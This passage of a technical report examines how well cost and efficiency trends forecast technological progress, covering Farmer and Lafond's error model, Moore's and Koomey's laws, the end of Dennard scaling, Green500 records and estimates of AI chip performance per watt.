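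The databases behind the forecasting tests have a similar bias. Farmer and Lafond chose 66 technologies mainly because data were available, then dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, nuclear electricity and American corn. This suits a study of improving technologies, but it relies on the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The tests therefore measure how well one can forecast technologies known to improve over the whole period, and can't measure how often a promising early trend disappears.

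Nagy and colleagues hoped that including many independent records would make the biases random. Lafond and colleagues, whose data come from much the same source, warn of a strong sample bias. They suspect the same bias in the early studies that made a 20% learning rate seem typical. In their table of 51 technologies, the median learning rate works out to about 34%, although their method of estimating early production raises the estimated rate for products whose production grows slowly.

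Progress can also jump above its earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, lists ten events that each advanced some measure of technology by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, along with 53 smaller or less certain cases. The group was looking for jumps, so its list can't be used to estimate how common they are, but it does show that they can happen even after a long period of steady progress.

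### Six laws tested on 62 technologies

In 2013 Nagy and colleagues made the first large statistical comparison of the rival laws, using records of 62 technologies that covered 10 to 39 years each. They ran hindcasts from every possible starting year and measured the errors on a logarithmic scale, so that a forecast of twice the true cost counts as the same size of error as a forecast of half the true cost.

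"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" tested the exponential trend, Wright's law and four alternatives. The first alternative was Wright's law with a one-year delay. The second, Goddard's law, relates cost to annual instead of cumulative production, on the view that economies of scale cause the savings. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combined Wright's law with Goddard's, and Nordhaus combined it with the exponential trend. The paper dropped Nordhaus's version because it forecast poorly.

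Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the exponential trend close behind. Goddard's law was worse at short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters in addition to the current scale of production. The combination of Wright and Goddard did worse at long horizons, probably because its extra parameter let it fit noise. But these differences were small. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so how regularly a technology has improved in the past is a better guide to forecast accuracy than which law is used.

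Errors also grew quickly with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The high end of the range is 4 times the low end after 11 years and almost 30 times after 21 years. They note that these ranges show only the typical error and are not confidence limits.

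The same forecast shows a weakness in their method. They fitted a straight line through all the past data and read future costs off it. Solar prices had risen above the line shortly before 2009, so the forecast began with a sudden drop in the first year.

### The random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond avoid this by starting each forecast from the latest observed cost. They assume that the logarithm of the cost, y, changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

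yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

This is a random walk with drift. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and the shocks, n, have a standard deviation of K. If a shortage of materials raises the price of solar modules by 20%, a fitted line implies that the price will soon return to the old trend. In the random walk, the price keeps changing at the same average rate, but from the new level. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the fitted line, especially over short horizons.

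To forecast the value of y in τ years, one estimates the drift from m past yearly changes, multiplies it by τ, and adds the result to the current y. The forecast error has two sources.

Each year's future shock is unpredictable and has a variance of K². The shocks are independent, so their variances add, and τ years of shocks contribute a variance of K²·τ.

The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. It is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies this variance by τ², so the error in the drift adds K²·τ²/m to the variance of the forecast.

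Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two contributions add:

variance of the forecast error = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term is larger until the forecast horizon is as long as the record, and after that the term for the uncertain drift is larger. The table shows the typical forecast error for a technology as volatile as solar modules (K = 0.15). Each entry is the factor by which the true cost will typically lie above or below the forecast (one standard deviation).

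| Yearly changes used | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Drift known exactly | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

A longer record barely improves a forecast one year ahead, but it nearly halves the typical error factor for a forecast 20 years ahead. More data can't reduce the error below the values in the last row.

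The formula treats K as known. When K must also be estimated from the same short record, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor doubles the error with five yearly changes but adds only 7% with 30.

The model also makes the estimated drift depend only on the first and last observations, because the intermediate values cancel when the changes are added up. An unusually good or bad year at either end of the record therefore affects the whole forecast.

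### How well the error formula works

To combine many short records, Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by its expected size, which puts volatile and steady technologies on the same scale. They made 6,391 hindcasts for the 53 improving technologies, each based on only five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts.

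However, the squared forecast errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to shocks that come in runs, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They added a term that carries part of each year's shock into the next. Direct estimates from the individual records suggested carrying over a share of about 0.25, but the model matched the observed errors only with a share of 0.63. Because they chose 0.63 to fit the errors, the agreement is not fully independent evidence for the model. It still offers some support, because a single value matched the errors at 20 different horizons, which was not guaranteed. Farmer and Lafond think the true value probably differs between technologies.

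Forecasts improved steadily as they used longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes that the data allowed. This suggests that growth rates did not shift often, because older data would then have made the forecasts worse. At long horizons, though, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. This bias was not statistically significant for horizons up to 11 years, and beyond that there were fewer technologies to test it on.

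Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules shows how much the runs matter. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and would cost about $0.15 in 2030 if the price kept falling by 10% a year in logarithmic terms. Allowing for runs, they put the probability that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price at roughly 5%, compared with only about 1% if shocks were independent. The 95% range, also allowing for runs, is about $0.02 to $1.20. The 33 yearly changes make the direction of change fairly certain but leave a wide range of possible prices 17 years ahead.

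### Does knowing future production help?

Lafond and colleagues extended this method to Wright's law. They assumed that each year's change in log cost equals b times the change in log cumulative production, plus a random shock. If production grows at a constant rate, the forecast error has the same variance as before, K²·(τ + τ²/m). If production grows twice as fast as in the past, the second term becomes four times as large, because the forecast depends more on the uncertain estimate of b.

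Lafond and colleagues used Wright's law to hindcast costs for 51 technologies and compared the results with forecasts from the exponential trend. Both methods usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount, and Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. The comparison favored Wright's law because its hindcasts used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Lafond and colleagues conclude that the exponential trend is simpler and almost as accurate for predicting the cost in a given year if production continues to grow as before.

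The choice between the two laws matters more when governments can speed up or slow down production, because the forecasts then differ. Nagy and colleagues could not determine which law is right because their database had too few cases in which production did not grow exponentially.

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, examined whether time or effort better explains technological improvement. According to Lafond and colleagues' summary, costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where the measure of experience did not grow exponentially, so the experience curve did not hold there. This favours time over experience, but experience was measured by patents per year, which reflect inventive effort more than production. An earlier study by Funk and Magee provides more direct evidence about production, since it found significant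 improvements in technologies that had hardly been produced commercially. Production therefore can't be the only source of improvement, but how much it contributes remains an open question.

Space launch shows what a Wright's law forecast has to assume. *From Sputnik to Starship* projects that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of this decade and $300 by 2040, if the payload launched grows by 13.3% a year. That is the average growth rate since 2010, when a statistical test suggests that the experience curve became steeper. If cumulative payload grows at the same rate, the projection implies that each doubling of cumulative payload cuts the cost by about 60%. Only four of Lafond and colleagues' 51 technologies had a steeper curve. The forecast may prove right, but it depends on both fast growth and an exceptional learning rate,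 and there are only about 15 years of data since the curve changed.

### Why Moore's law lasted

Most of these studies treat a technology's rate of improvement as constant and do not examine what maintains it. That question has received more attention for Moore's law, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for almost half a century.

Chipmakers had a strong financial incentive to keep fitting more transistors on each silicon wafer. The blog Shape of Code explains that doubling the number of transistors on a wafer yields about twice as many chips of the same design. Processing the wafer costs more, but much less than twice as much, so each chip becomes cheaper. Laying out larger designs by hand, however, would have required an exponentially growing number of engineers. Shape of Code estimates that without software to automate this work, chips would have stopped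 growing at around 150,000 transistors in the early 1980s.

The trend also became a target. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials and design software at the same time, and many separate companies develop these years in advance. From the 1990s, the industry published shared roadmaps that set out what each generation should achieve and when. Suppliers could then plan for the expected date, and a chipmaker that missed it risked falling behind its competitors. The regular progress therefore partly reflects how the industry organised itself, and may not continue if the companies stop coordinating or change their goals.

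Meeting the target took ever more research. In the working paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. They divided the total by the wage of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers it could pay for. This number grew by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. They assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant rate, so each researcher's contribution to that rate fell by the same factor, or about 6.8% a year. The version published in 2020 also gives a factor of more than 18.

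With the research effort of 1971 and the research productivity of 2014, the number of transistors on a chip would double only every 36 years. This calculation relies on the same assumption as the productivity measure, that growth is proportional to the number of researchers.

The factor depends on which spending counts as relevant. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's research by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, the factor fell to 8. A broader definition gave 26. Intel alone gave 347, but that figure mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Research effort rose greatly under all of these definitions. Bloom and colleagues assumed that Moore's law had not slowed, so any slowdown would make the decline in productivity steeper than they estimated.

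They also found declining research productivity in agriculture and medicine. US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat rose by about 1.5% a year from 1960, while research to improve corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. In medicine, where they measured progress by the fall in deaths from cancer and heart disease, research productivity declined by roughly 5% a year. The decline is easier to see in medicine than in chips because medicine had no comparable exponential trend.

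Bloom and colleagues admit that their paper's title can mislead. They define an idea as something that improves a technology by a constant percentage, so a researcher who adds a fixed number of transistors each year counts as less and less productive. They suggest that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They also suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because research effort grew so fast and used up the easier improvements. If this is right, the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep Moore's law steady, and the trend would have gradually slowed under a constant research budget.

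## Computing efficiency since the 1940s, and the end of Dennard scaling

### Koomey's law

The longest record of performance per watt begins in 1946 with ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from then until 2009. This is about 55% growth a year, or roughly a trillionfold in total. People now call the trend Koomey's law.

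For each machine, Koomey and colleagues divided the number of computations it could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. Most of the speeds came from William Nordhaus, an economist who had rated more than 200 computers on a common scale. For newer machines he had not rated, they multiplied his rating of a Dell computer by the ratio of the new machine's score to the Dell's on another measure of speed. An earlier version of the paper, *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (2009), describes the data in more detail.

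Koomey and colleagues were stricter about power and left out any machine without a measurement, because the rating printed on a computer's power supply is typically two or three times what the machine draws in operation. For a handful of machines from around 2001, they added 20 watts to a reading taken while the computer was idle. For three computers with powerful graphics cards, they counted the cards' electricity but none of their computation. They thought the same trend should in principle apply to GPUs, but left that to further research. Koomey's law therefore describes general-purpose computers and doesn't by itself support any particular rate for AI chips.

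### How well a single line fits

An exponential trend explains 98.3% of the variation in the logarithmic data for the 76 machines in the 2009 version. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.53 to 1.62 years. The efficiency of personal computers alone grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 1.52 years from 1975 to 2009, and Koomey (2010) reports that an exponential trend explains 97.0% of the variation in their logarithmic data.

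The fit is less impressive than these percentages suggest. They measure scatter around the line relative to total variation, and when efficiency rises a trillionfold, even large errors are a tiny share of the total. A typical machine's efficiency differed from the line by a factor of about 3.4, or nearly three years of progress at the average rate.

Progress was also uneven. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube era, from 1946 to 1958, but that estimate is based on only ten machines, and its confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.4 years. Around 1960, manufacturers began to sell large numbers of computers made with transistors. The most efficient machines of those years did about 100 times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. Among the 19 machines from 1958 to 1963, the year explains only 21% of the variation in efficiency. Improvement then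 slowed while engineers built computers from individual transistors instead of chips.

### The slowdown after 2000

Koomey writes in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that he had not examined the years after 2000 in detail for the 2011 article. When he re-examined the same data, he found that efficiency had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000, or grown about 31% a year. At that rate, efficiency improves 14-fold in a decade, compared with 83-fold at the old rate. (His first published figure, in *Our article, "Efficiency's brief reprieve"* (2015), was 2.7 years.)

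The slowdown was easy to miss in the full record. After nine years at the slower rate, computers in 2009 were about one-fifth as efficient as they would have been at the old rate. This gap is not much larger than the ordinary scatter in the data, a factor of 3.4, and it is barely visible on a chart that covers a trillionfold increase.

The 2.6-year estimate is based on limited data. Only four of the years after 2000 have more than a few machines, and the most and least efficient machines in each of those years differ by a factor of two or three. The estimate gained support when AMD, a designer of processors and GPUs, gave Koomey data for 2008 to 2016 that fell almost exactly on the slower trend line. AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing* also gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years by 2015, but that figure comes from Koomey's work, so it isn't independent evidence.

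### Full load and typical use

The AMD comparison comes from *Energy Efficiency of Computing*, an article in Electronic Design by Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD. They argued that efficiency at full load is the wrong measure for most computers, which run at their peak only 1% to 2% of the time. They proposed a second measure, typical-use efficiency, which divides a computer's maximum speed by its average power over a year of normal use. Speed and power are both expressed relative to a base year, so the measure shows a trend rather than an absolute level.

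The two measures can change by very different amounts. Suppose a laptop draws 50 watts at full load 2% of the time and 10 watts when idle the rest of the time, for an average of 10.8 watts. Halving the idle power cuts the average to 5.9 watts and raises typical-use efficiency by 83%, although each computation takes as much energy as before.

The typical-use efficiency of AMD's notebook chips doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. For servers, Koomey and Naffziger used results from SPECpower, a benchmark that measures power at several levels of load. They calculated typical-use efficiency by dividing each server's peak speed by its power at 10% load, a level common in company data centres. Between 2009 and 2016, typical-use efficiency doubled every 1.7 years, while efficiency at full load doubled every 2.9 years.

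They projected that typical-use efficiency would double every 1.5 years from 2008 to 2020. AMD later reported a 31.7-fold improvement in its mobile processors from 2014 to 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. But such gains end as idle power approaches zero. If the laptop in the example used no power when idle, it would average 1 watt, and any further improvement would have to come from using less energy for computation. Koomey and Naffziger expected laptops to approach this point in the 2020s.

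The distinction matters for AI because operators try to keep expensive accelerators busy. Koomey and Naffziger found that efficiency was improving at about the slower, full-load rate for companies such as Google and Amazon, whose servers are much busier than those of ordinary firms. Full load is the more relevant measure for a data centre that trains AI models around the clock, and the rapid efficiency gains in laptops are a poor guide.

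### Dennard's rules

Much of the rapid improvement before 2000 came from smaller transistors. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effects of dividing all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor k.

The gate stores electric charge, and its capacitance measures how much charge it holds per volt. Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulation beneath it. The area falls by a factor of k² and the thickness by a factor of k, so capacitance falls by a factor of k.

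Switching the transistor means charging or discharging the gate, which takes energy proportional to capacitance times voltage squared:

E ∝ C·V²

C falls by k and V² falls by k², so the energy per switch falls by k³.

The delay is C·V/I, the time the current I takes to move the charge C·V. The charge falls by k². The lower voltage alone would also reduce the current by k², but the thinner insulation strengthens the gate's effect by k, so the current falls only by k. The delay therefore falls by k, and the transistor can switch k times as often.

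A transistor's power is the energy it uses per switch divided by the time between switches. Energy falls by a factor of k³ and time by a factor of k, so power per transistor falls by a factor of k². The area of each transistor falls by the same factor, so power per unit of area stays constant. Engineers call this result Dennard scaling.

A new generation of chips traditionally had k = 1.4, which makes each transistor about 30% shorter and narrower.

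| Quantity | Divided by | Relative to the previous generation (k = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and voltage | k | 0.71 |
| Capacitance | k | 0.71 |
| Delay | k | 0.71 |
| Area per transistor | k² | 0.51 |
| Power per transistor | k² | 0.51 |
| Energy per switch | k³ | 0.36 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1.00 |

A chip of the same size could then hold twice as many transistors, and run them 40% faster, without using more power. Each joule powered 2.7 times as many switching operations. If a new generation arrives every two years and each computation needs the same number of switching operations, efficiency doubles every 1.4 years.

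The measured figure for personal computers, 1.52 years, is close to this. Real progress was plausibly a little slower than the ideal because chipmakers kept the supply voltage at about 5 volts for long periods instead of lowering it with every generation. Koomey and colleagues also point out that computers lose energy in power supplies, disk drives and other parts, which don't necessarily improve as fast as chips.

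### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard's rules require the voltage to fall in step with the transistor's dimensions, but by about 2005 chipmakers could no longer lower it that fast. The obstacle is the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on. A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, so engineers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold to keep the transistor from becoming slow.

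A transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold voltage falls. At room temperature, a typical transistor's leakage rises tenfold each time the threshold falls by 70 to 100 millivolts (the theoretical minimum is about 60). Lowering the threshold from 0.35 to 0.25 volts, a factor of 1.4, would therefore typically raise leakage by a factor of 10 to 27. Early transistors leaked so little that designers could ignore such increases, but after several generations leakage had become a substantial part of a chip's power. Leakage also heats the chip, and a hotter chip leaks more.

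If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor reduces its switching energy only by lowering its capacitance. With k = 1.4, the energy falls by a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of 2.7. With a new generation every two years, efficiency would then double about every 4.1 years. For the period after 2000, Koomey measured a doubling time of 2.6 years, which is between this figure and the 1.4 years of ideal Dennard scaling. Small further cuts in voltage and better chip designs presumably explain why efficiency doubled faster than every 4.1 years.

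Koomey puts the end of Dennard scaling at around 2000, while other accounts place it between 2005 and 2007. These dates are compatible if the benefits faded over several years. Chipmakers could keep raising clock speeds for a while after voltage reductions began to lag behind shrinking transistors, but only by letting chips run hotter.

### More cores and dark silicon

Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 because they would have used too much power. The clock speeds of fast processors have since stayed at around 4 to 6 gigahertz. If they had continued to rise by 40% every two years from 4 gigahertz in 2005, they would have passed 100 gigahertz by 2025.

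Chipmakers continued to fit more transistors on each chip and used them to build several processor cores. Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be divided among them. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times faster. Neural networks are unusually easy to divide because most of their arithmetic consists of independent multiplications.

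Adding cores does not remove the limit on power. If voltage and clock speed stay fixed and k = 1.4, each transistor uses 1/1.4 as much power as in the previous generation. A chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, so its total power rises by a factor of 1.4. Without better cooling, only about 71% of the transistors can switch at full speed at once. After another generation, this share falls to about half.

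Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the part of a chip that has to stay off. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling*, combined models of transistors, cores and programs to estimate how large this part would become. They projected that 21% of a fixed-size chip would have to be off in the 22-nanometre generation, then a year away, and more than half in the 8-nanometre generation. This assumes that designers fill the chip with ordinary cores. Designers can instead use some of the area for memory, which needs less power, or for accelerators, which do one kind of work with less energy.

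Before 2005, designers who shrank transistors to make chips faster also made the chips more efficient. Since then, to make chips faster, they have had to find other sources of efficiency or let chips draw more power, and AI chip makers have done both.

### The Green500 record

The Green500 extends the record beyond Koomey's data. It ranks the machines on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers, by speed per watt on a benchmark called High Performance Linpack. The benchmark solves a large system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. The table shows the leading system on some of the Green500 lists. A GFLOP is a billion operations.

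| List | Most efficient system | GFLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | Blue Gene/Q prototype, US | 1.7 |
| June 2012 | Blue Gene/Q, US | 2.1 |
| November 2014 | L-CSC, Germany | 5.3 |
| Mid-2015 | Shoubu, Japan | 7.0 |
| June 2016 | Shoubu, Japan | 6.7 |
| November 2024 | JEDI, Germany | above 70.9 |
| November 2025 | KAIROS, France | 73.3 |
| November 2026 | KAIROS, France | 73.3 |

For November 2024, the table uses the figure that TOP500 (2024) gives for the runner-up, ROMEO-2025, as a lower limit on the leader's efficiency. From November 2010 to November 2024, the leader's efficiency doubled about every 2.6 years, the same as Koomey's rate after 2000. The fastest supercomputers, which are not necessarily the most efficient, improved at a similar rate. Roadrunner, the fastest in June 2008, achieved 0.38 GFLOP per joule, and LineShine, a Chinese system that took first place in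 2026, achieves 52, a doubling every 2.5 years.

Since late 2024, however, the efficiency record has hardly improved. KAIROS, already first in the list of TOP500 (2025), is at most 3% more efficient than JEDI. Both use NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. The other systems in the top ten published by TOP500 (2026) in June also use the GH200 or H100, or AMD's MI300A, and all these chips were on the market by the end of 2023. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026) reports that the ten most efficient systems were the same in November. The doubling time becomes 2.9 years when measured from 2010 to November 2026.

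The stall may have little to do with the limits of the technology. Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports the organisers' explanation that AI companies are buying up the available hardware and that technical progress has not slowed. This is plausible because the ranking can only improve when someone builds a new supercomputer and submits its results.

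The benchmark also misses much of the progress in AI chips. It requires 64-bit arithmetic, while AI developers use 16 bits or fewer. In the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), William Dally of NVIDIA attributes the large efficiency gains of AI chips over the past decade to shorter number formats, not smaller transistors. A chip could become much more efficient at 4-bit arithmetic without rising in the Green500, so the list can't show whether efficiency gains in AI chips have slowed.

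The Green500's figures also depend on how operators run the test. Dividing KAIROS's benchmark speed by the power listed beside it gives about 66 GFLOP per joule instead of the published 73. For Capella, a German system in sixth place, the same calculation gives 54 instead of 68, a difference equal to about ten months of progress at Koomey's slower rate. These differences presumably arise because operators may submit a separate run tuned for efficiency. TOP500 also notes that among machines with identical technology, smaller ones tend to be more efficient.

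Among the largest machines, newer systems aren't always more efficient. JUPITER Booster in Germany, which uses the same processor as KAIROS, achieves about 63 GFLOP per joule. El Capitan in the United States achieves 61, and Frontier, which dates from 2022, achieves 55. LineShine is faster than all of them but less efficient, probably because it uses only CPUs.

### What a break after half a century implies

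Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had extrapolated Koomey's law with a doubling time of 1.57 years, and efficiency had then doubled every 2.6 years. The forecast would have been almost six times too high after ten years and more than 30 times too high after twenty. The forecaster would have had over fifty years of data, far more than exist for AI chips.

The narrow confidence interval of 1.53 to 1.62 years shows how precisely the data determine the growth rate if that rate is constant. It does not account for the possibility that the rate will change, and in this case such a change caused most of the error.

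The break also took a long time to recognise. The gap between the old and new trends grew by about 19% a year, so it took seven years to match a single machine's typical deviation from the trend. In 2009, Koomey and colleagues wrote that they had "every reason to believe" the trends would continue for at least five to ten years. They based this partly on the physicist Richard Feynman's 1985 estimate that efficiency could improve by a factor of 100 billion. Computers had since improved by a factor of only about 40,000. But the distance to a physical limit doesn't determine the speed of progress towards it. Koomey and Naffziger published the slowdown in 2015, about 15 years after it began. AI chips with tensor cores date only from 2017, so a similar change in their trend could still be undetected.

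A change in the underlying technology doesn't always break a trend, and efficiency kept rising rapidly when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. But Dennard's rules depend on a falling voltage, so signs that the voltage could not fall much further gave engineers a reason to expect slower progress, even while the data still fitted the old trend line. Moore reasoned in a similar way in 1975, when he forecast a slowdown because one source of growth was nearly used up.

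Forecasters can also guard against a change in the growth rate by giving more weight to recent data. If the rate is constant, using the last 10 yearly changes instead of 50 increases the typical error of a ten-year forecast by about 30% on a logarithmic scale, according to Farmer and Lafond's error formula. That increase is small compared with a sixfold error if the rate has changed. Giving more weight to recent data would have worked fairly well for computers after 2000, because the slower trend was quite steady. Koomey's data, the SPECpower servers and the Green500 up to 2024 all give doubling times between 2.6 and 2.9 years.

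## Chip specifications: how fast rated performance per watt has grown

Estimates of how long AI chips take to double their performance per watt range from 1.4 to 3.0 years. They vary much more than the estimates for computers and supercomputers since 2000, even though they all divide rated speed by rated power. Epoch AI published the longest estimate in 2023, and Rahman published a shorter one in 2024. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT (2026), gives the shortest estimates. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, by Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues at Google (2026), gives a series for five generations of the company's own chips, called TPUs.

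| Study | Chips | Period | Number format | Method | Doubling time of performance per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 machine-learning accelerators | 2010–2023 | FP32 | Fitted trend | 3.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | General GPUs, from a set of 1,948 | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Fitted trend | 2.7 years |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading GPUs and TPUs | To 2024 | Tensor FP16 | Historical trend | 2.0 years |
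| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Fastest NVIDIA GPU of each year (18) | 2007–2025 | FP32 at first, then FP16, then tensor FP16 | Log-linear regression | 1.57 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 NVIDIA datacentre GPUs | 2007–2025 | The same, but with sparse ratings | Log-linear regression | 1.39 years |
| Jouppi and colleagues | 5 Google TPUs | 2017–2025 | BF16, with FP8 for the newest | First chip against last | 1.6 years |
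| Jouppi and colleagues | 5 Google TPUs | 2017–2025 | BF16 only | First chip against last | 2.1 years |

BF16 is a 16-bit number format that Google designed for neural networks. The two TPU doubling times follow from the relative efficiencies that Jouppi and colleagues give for each generation.

### Epoch AI's estimates

For its 2023 study, Epoch AI collected the specifications of 47 accelerators that researchers had commonly used for machine learning, 43 of which had the figures needed to calculate efficiency. It used their ratings for ordinary FP32 arithmetic, which go back to the start of the period. When Epoch AI resampled the data 1,000 times to see how much the result depended on individual chips, 90% of the doubling times fell between 2.7 and 3.3 years. The most efficient chip, NVIDIA's L40, achieved 0.30 TFLOP per joule. General GPUs improved slightly faster in FP32 efficiency than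 the chips popular with AI researchers.

FP32 ratings already understated how fast the chips could run AI workloads. On average, accelerators ran about 8 times as fast with tensor cores and FP16 as in ordinary FP32, and the H100 ran about 15 times as fast. But Epoch AI had tensor FP16 ratings for only eight chips, too few to estimate a trend. It therefore left the shorter formats out of the growth rate and reported them as a separate improvement, equivalent to several years of ordinary progress.

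Rahman's October 2024 estimate of 40% a year covers leading chips and compares the best of them in tensor FP16. Meta's MTIA was the most efficient, at up to 2.1 TFLOP per joule, followed by the H100 at 1.4. But the second version of MTIA has less than a fifth of the H100's speed in this format, according to the chip-by-chip list that accompanies Epoch AI's estimate of growth in speed. Selecting the most efficient chips therefore produces a different series from selecting the fastest.

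Epoch AI's topic page *AI energy use*, which lists work as recent as September 2026, still gives an improvement of roughly 40% a year.

### NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only NVIDIA, which has over 90% of the datacentre GPU market. They collected the specifications of 102 models, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They also made a smaller set of the 18 fastest chips with a published price, including at most one from each year. They ranked chips by the average of their peak speeds in FP16, FP32 and FP64.

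NVIDIA's GPUs had no circuits for FP16 until 2016. Earlier chips could only imitate the format in software, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used those chips' FP32 speeds in the FP16 series. From 2016 they used FP16 speeds on the ordinary circuits, and from 2017 on tensor cores.

They then fitted an exponential trend to each quantity by linear regression on its logarithm. The slope, β, gives an annual growth rate of e^β − 1. Since the logarithm of a ratio is the difference of the logarithms, β for performance per watt is β for speed minus β for power. For the fastest chips, this is 0.523 − 0.083 = 0.440, or about 55% a year.

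| Fastest NVIDIA GPU of each year | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 68.7% | 1.32 years |
| Rated power | 8.6% | 8.45 years |
| FP16 speed per watt | 55.4% | 1.57 years |
| FP32 speed per watt | about 45% | about 1.9 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 2.68 years |
| Memory bandwidth per watt | 19.4% | 3.92 years |

(The row for FP32 per watt follows from the separate growth rates for speed and power. It includes TF32, a shortened format that tensor cores use in place of FP32.)

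The regression explains 96% of the variation in FP16 performance per watt. With 18 chips, a fit this close gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 1.7 years for the doubling time, if the true rate is constant. The full set of 102 chips gives almost the same growth rate, about 55% a year, because speed and power both grew more slowly than among the fastest chips. Power grew more slowly because 60 of the 102 models are rated between 200 and 300 watts.

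Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic circuits, and the chip has to wait when data arrive too slowly. At the fitted rates, arithmetic per watt grows about 80-fold in ten years and bandwidth per watt about 6-fold. A program that does a lot of arithmetic on each number it loads can benefit from most of the growth in arithmetic, but one that uses each number only once is limited to the growth in bandwidth. Epoch AI has since started to take this into account. Jason Li's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compares chips by their memory and their communication with each other as well as their FLOP/s.

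Every study based on NVIDIA's datasheets is also affected by the fact that a chip can't sustain its rated speed at its rated power. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the speed ratings assume a boost clock, a high frequency that would soon push the chip past its TDP. If the gap between rated and sustainable performance has stayed about the same, it affects the level of performance per watt but not the growth rate. Information on the newest chips is also less complete, so for the B200 and B300 the MIT group worked backwards from the ratings of systems that contain several GPUs.

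The MIT doubling time of 1.57 years is the same as the one Koomey and colleagues found for computers between 1946 and 2009. The two figures measure different things, so the match doesn't show that AI chips have returned to the earlier trend. Koomey and colleagues used the measured electricity consumption of whole computers at full load and rated all the machines on one performance scale. The MIT figure uses the peak speed and rated power of a single component, and the operation it counts changes from FP32 to FP16 during the period. Small changes to the MIT definition also remove the match. The doubling time is about 1.9 years for FP32 and 1.39 years when sparse ratings count.

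### Google's TPUs

Google's series is shorter than NVIDIA's, but Google designed all its chips for the same purpose and has hardly changed their basic layout. Jouppi and colleagues compare whole supercomputers, which grew from 256 TPUs to 9,216, and divide each one's peak speed by its TDP.

| Chip | Year | BF16 TFLOP/s per chip | Performance per watt (TPU v2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 1 |
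| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 1.8 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 4.9 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 5.2 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 29.3 |

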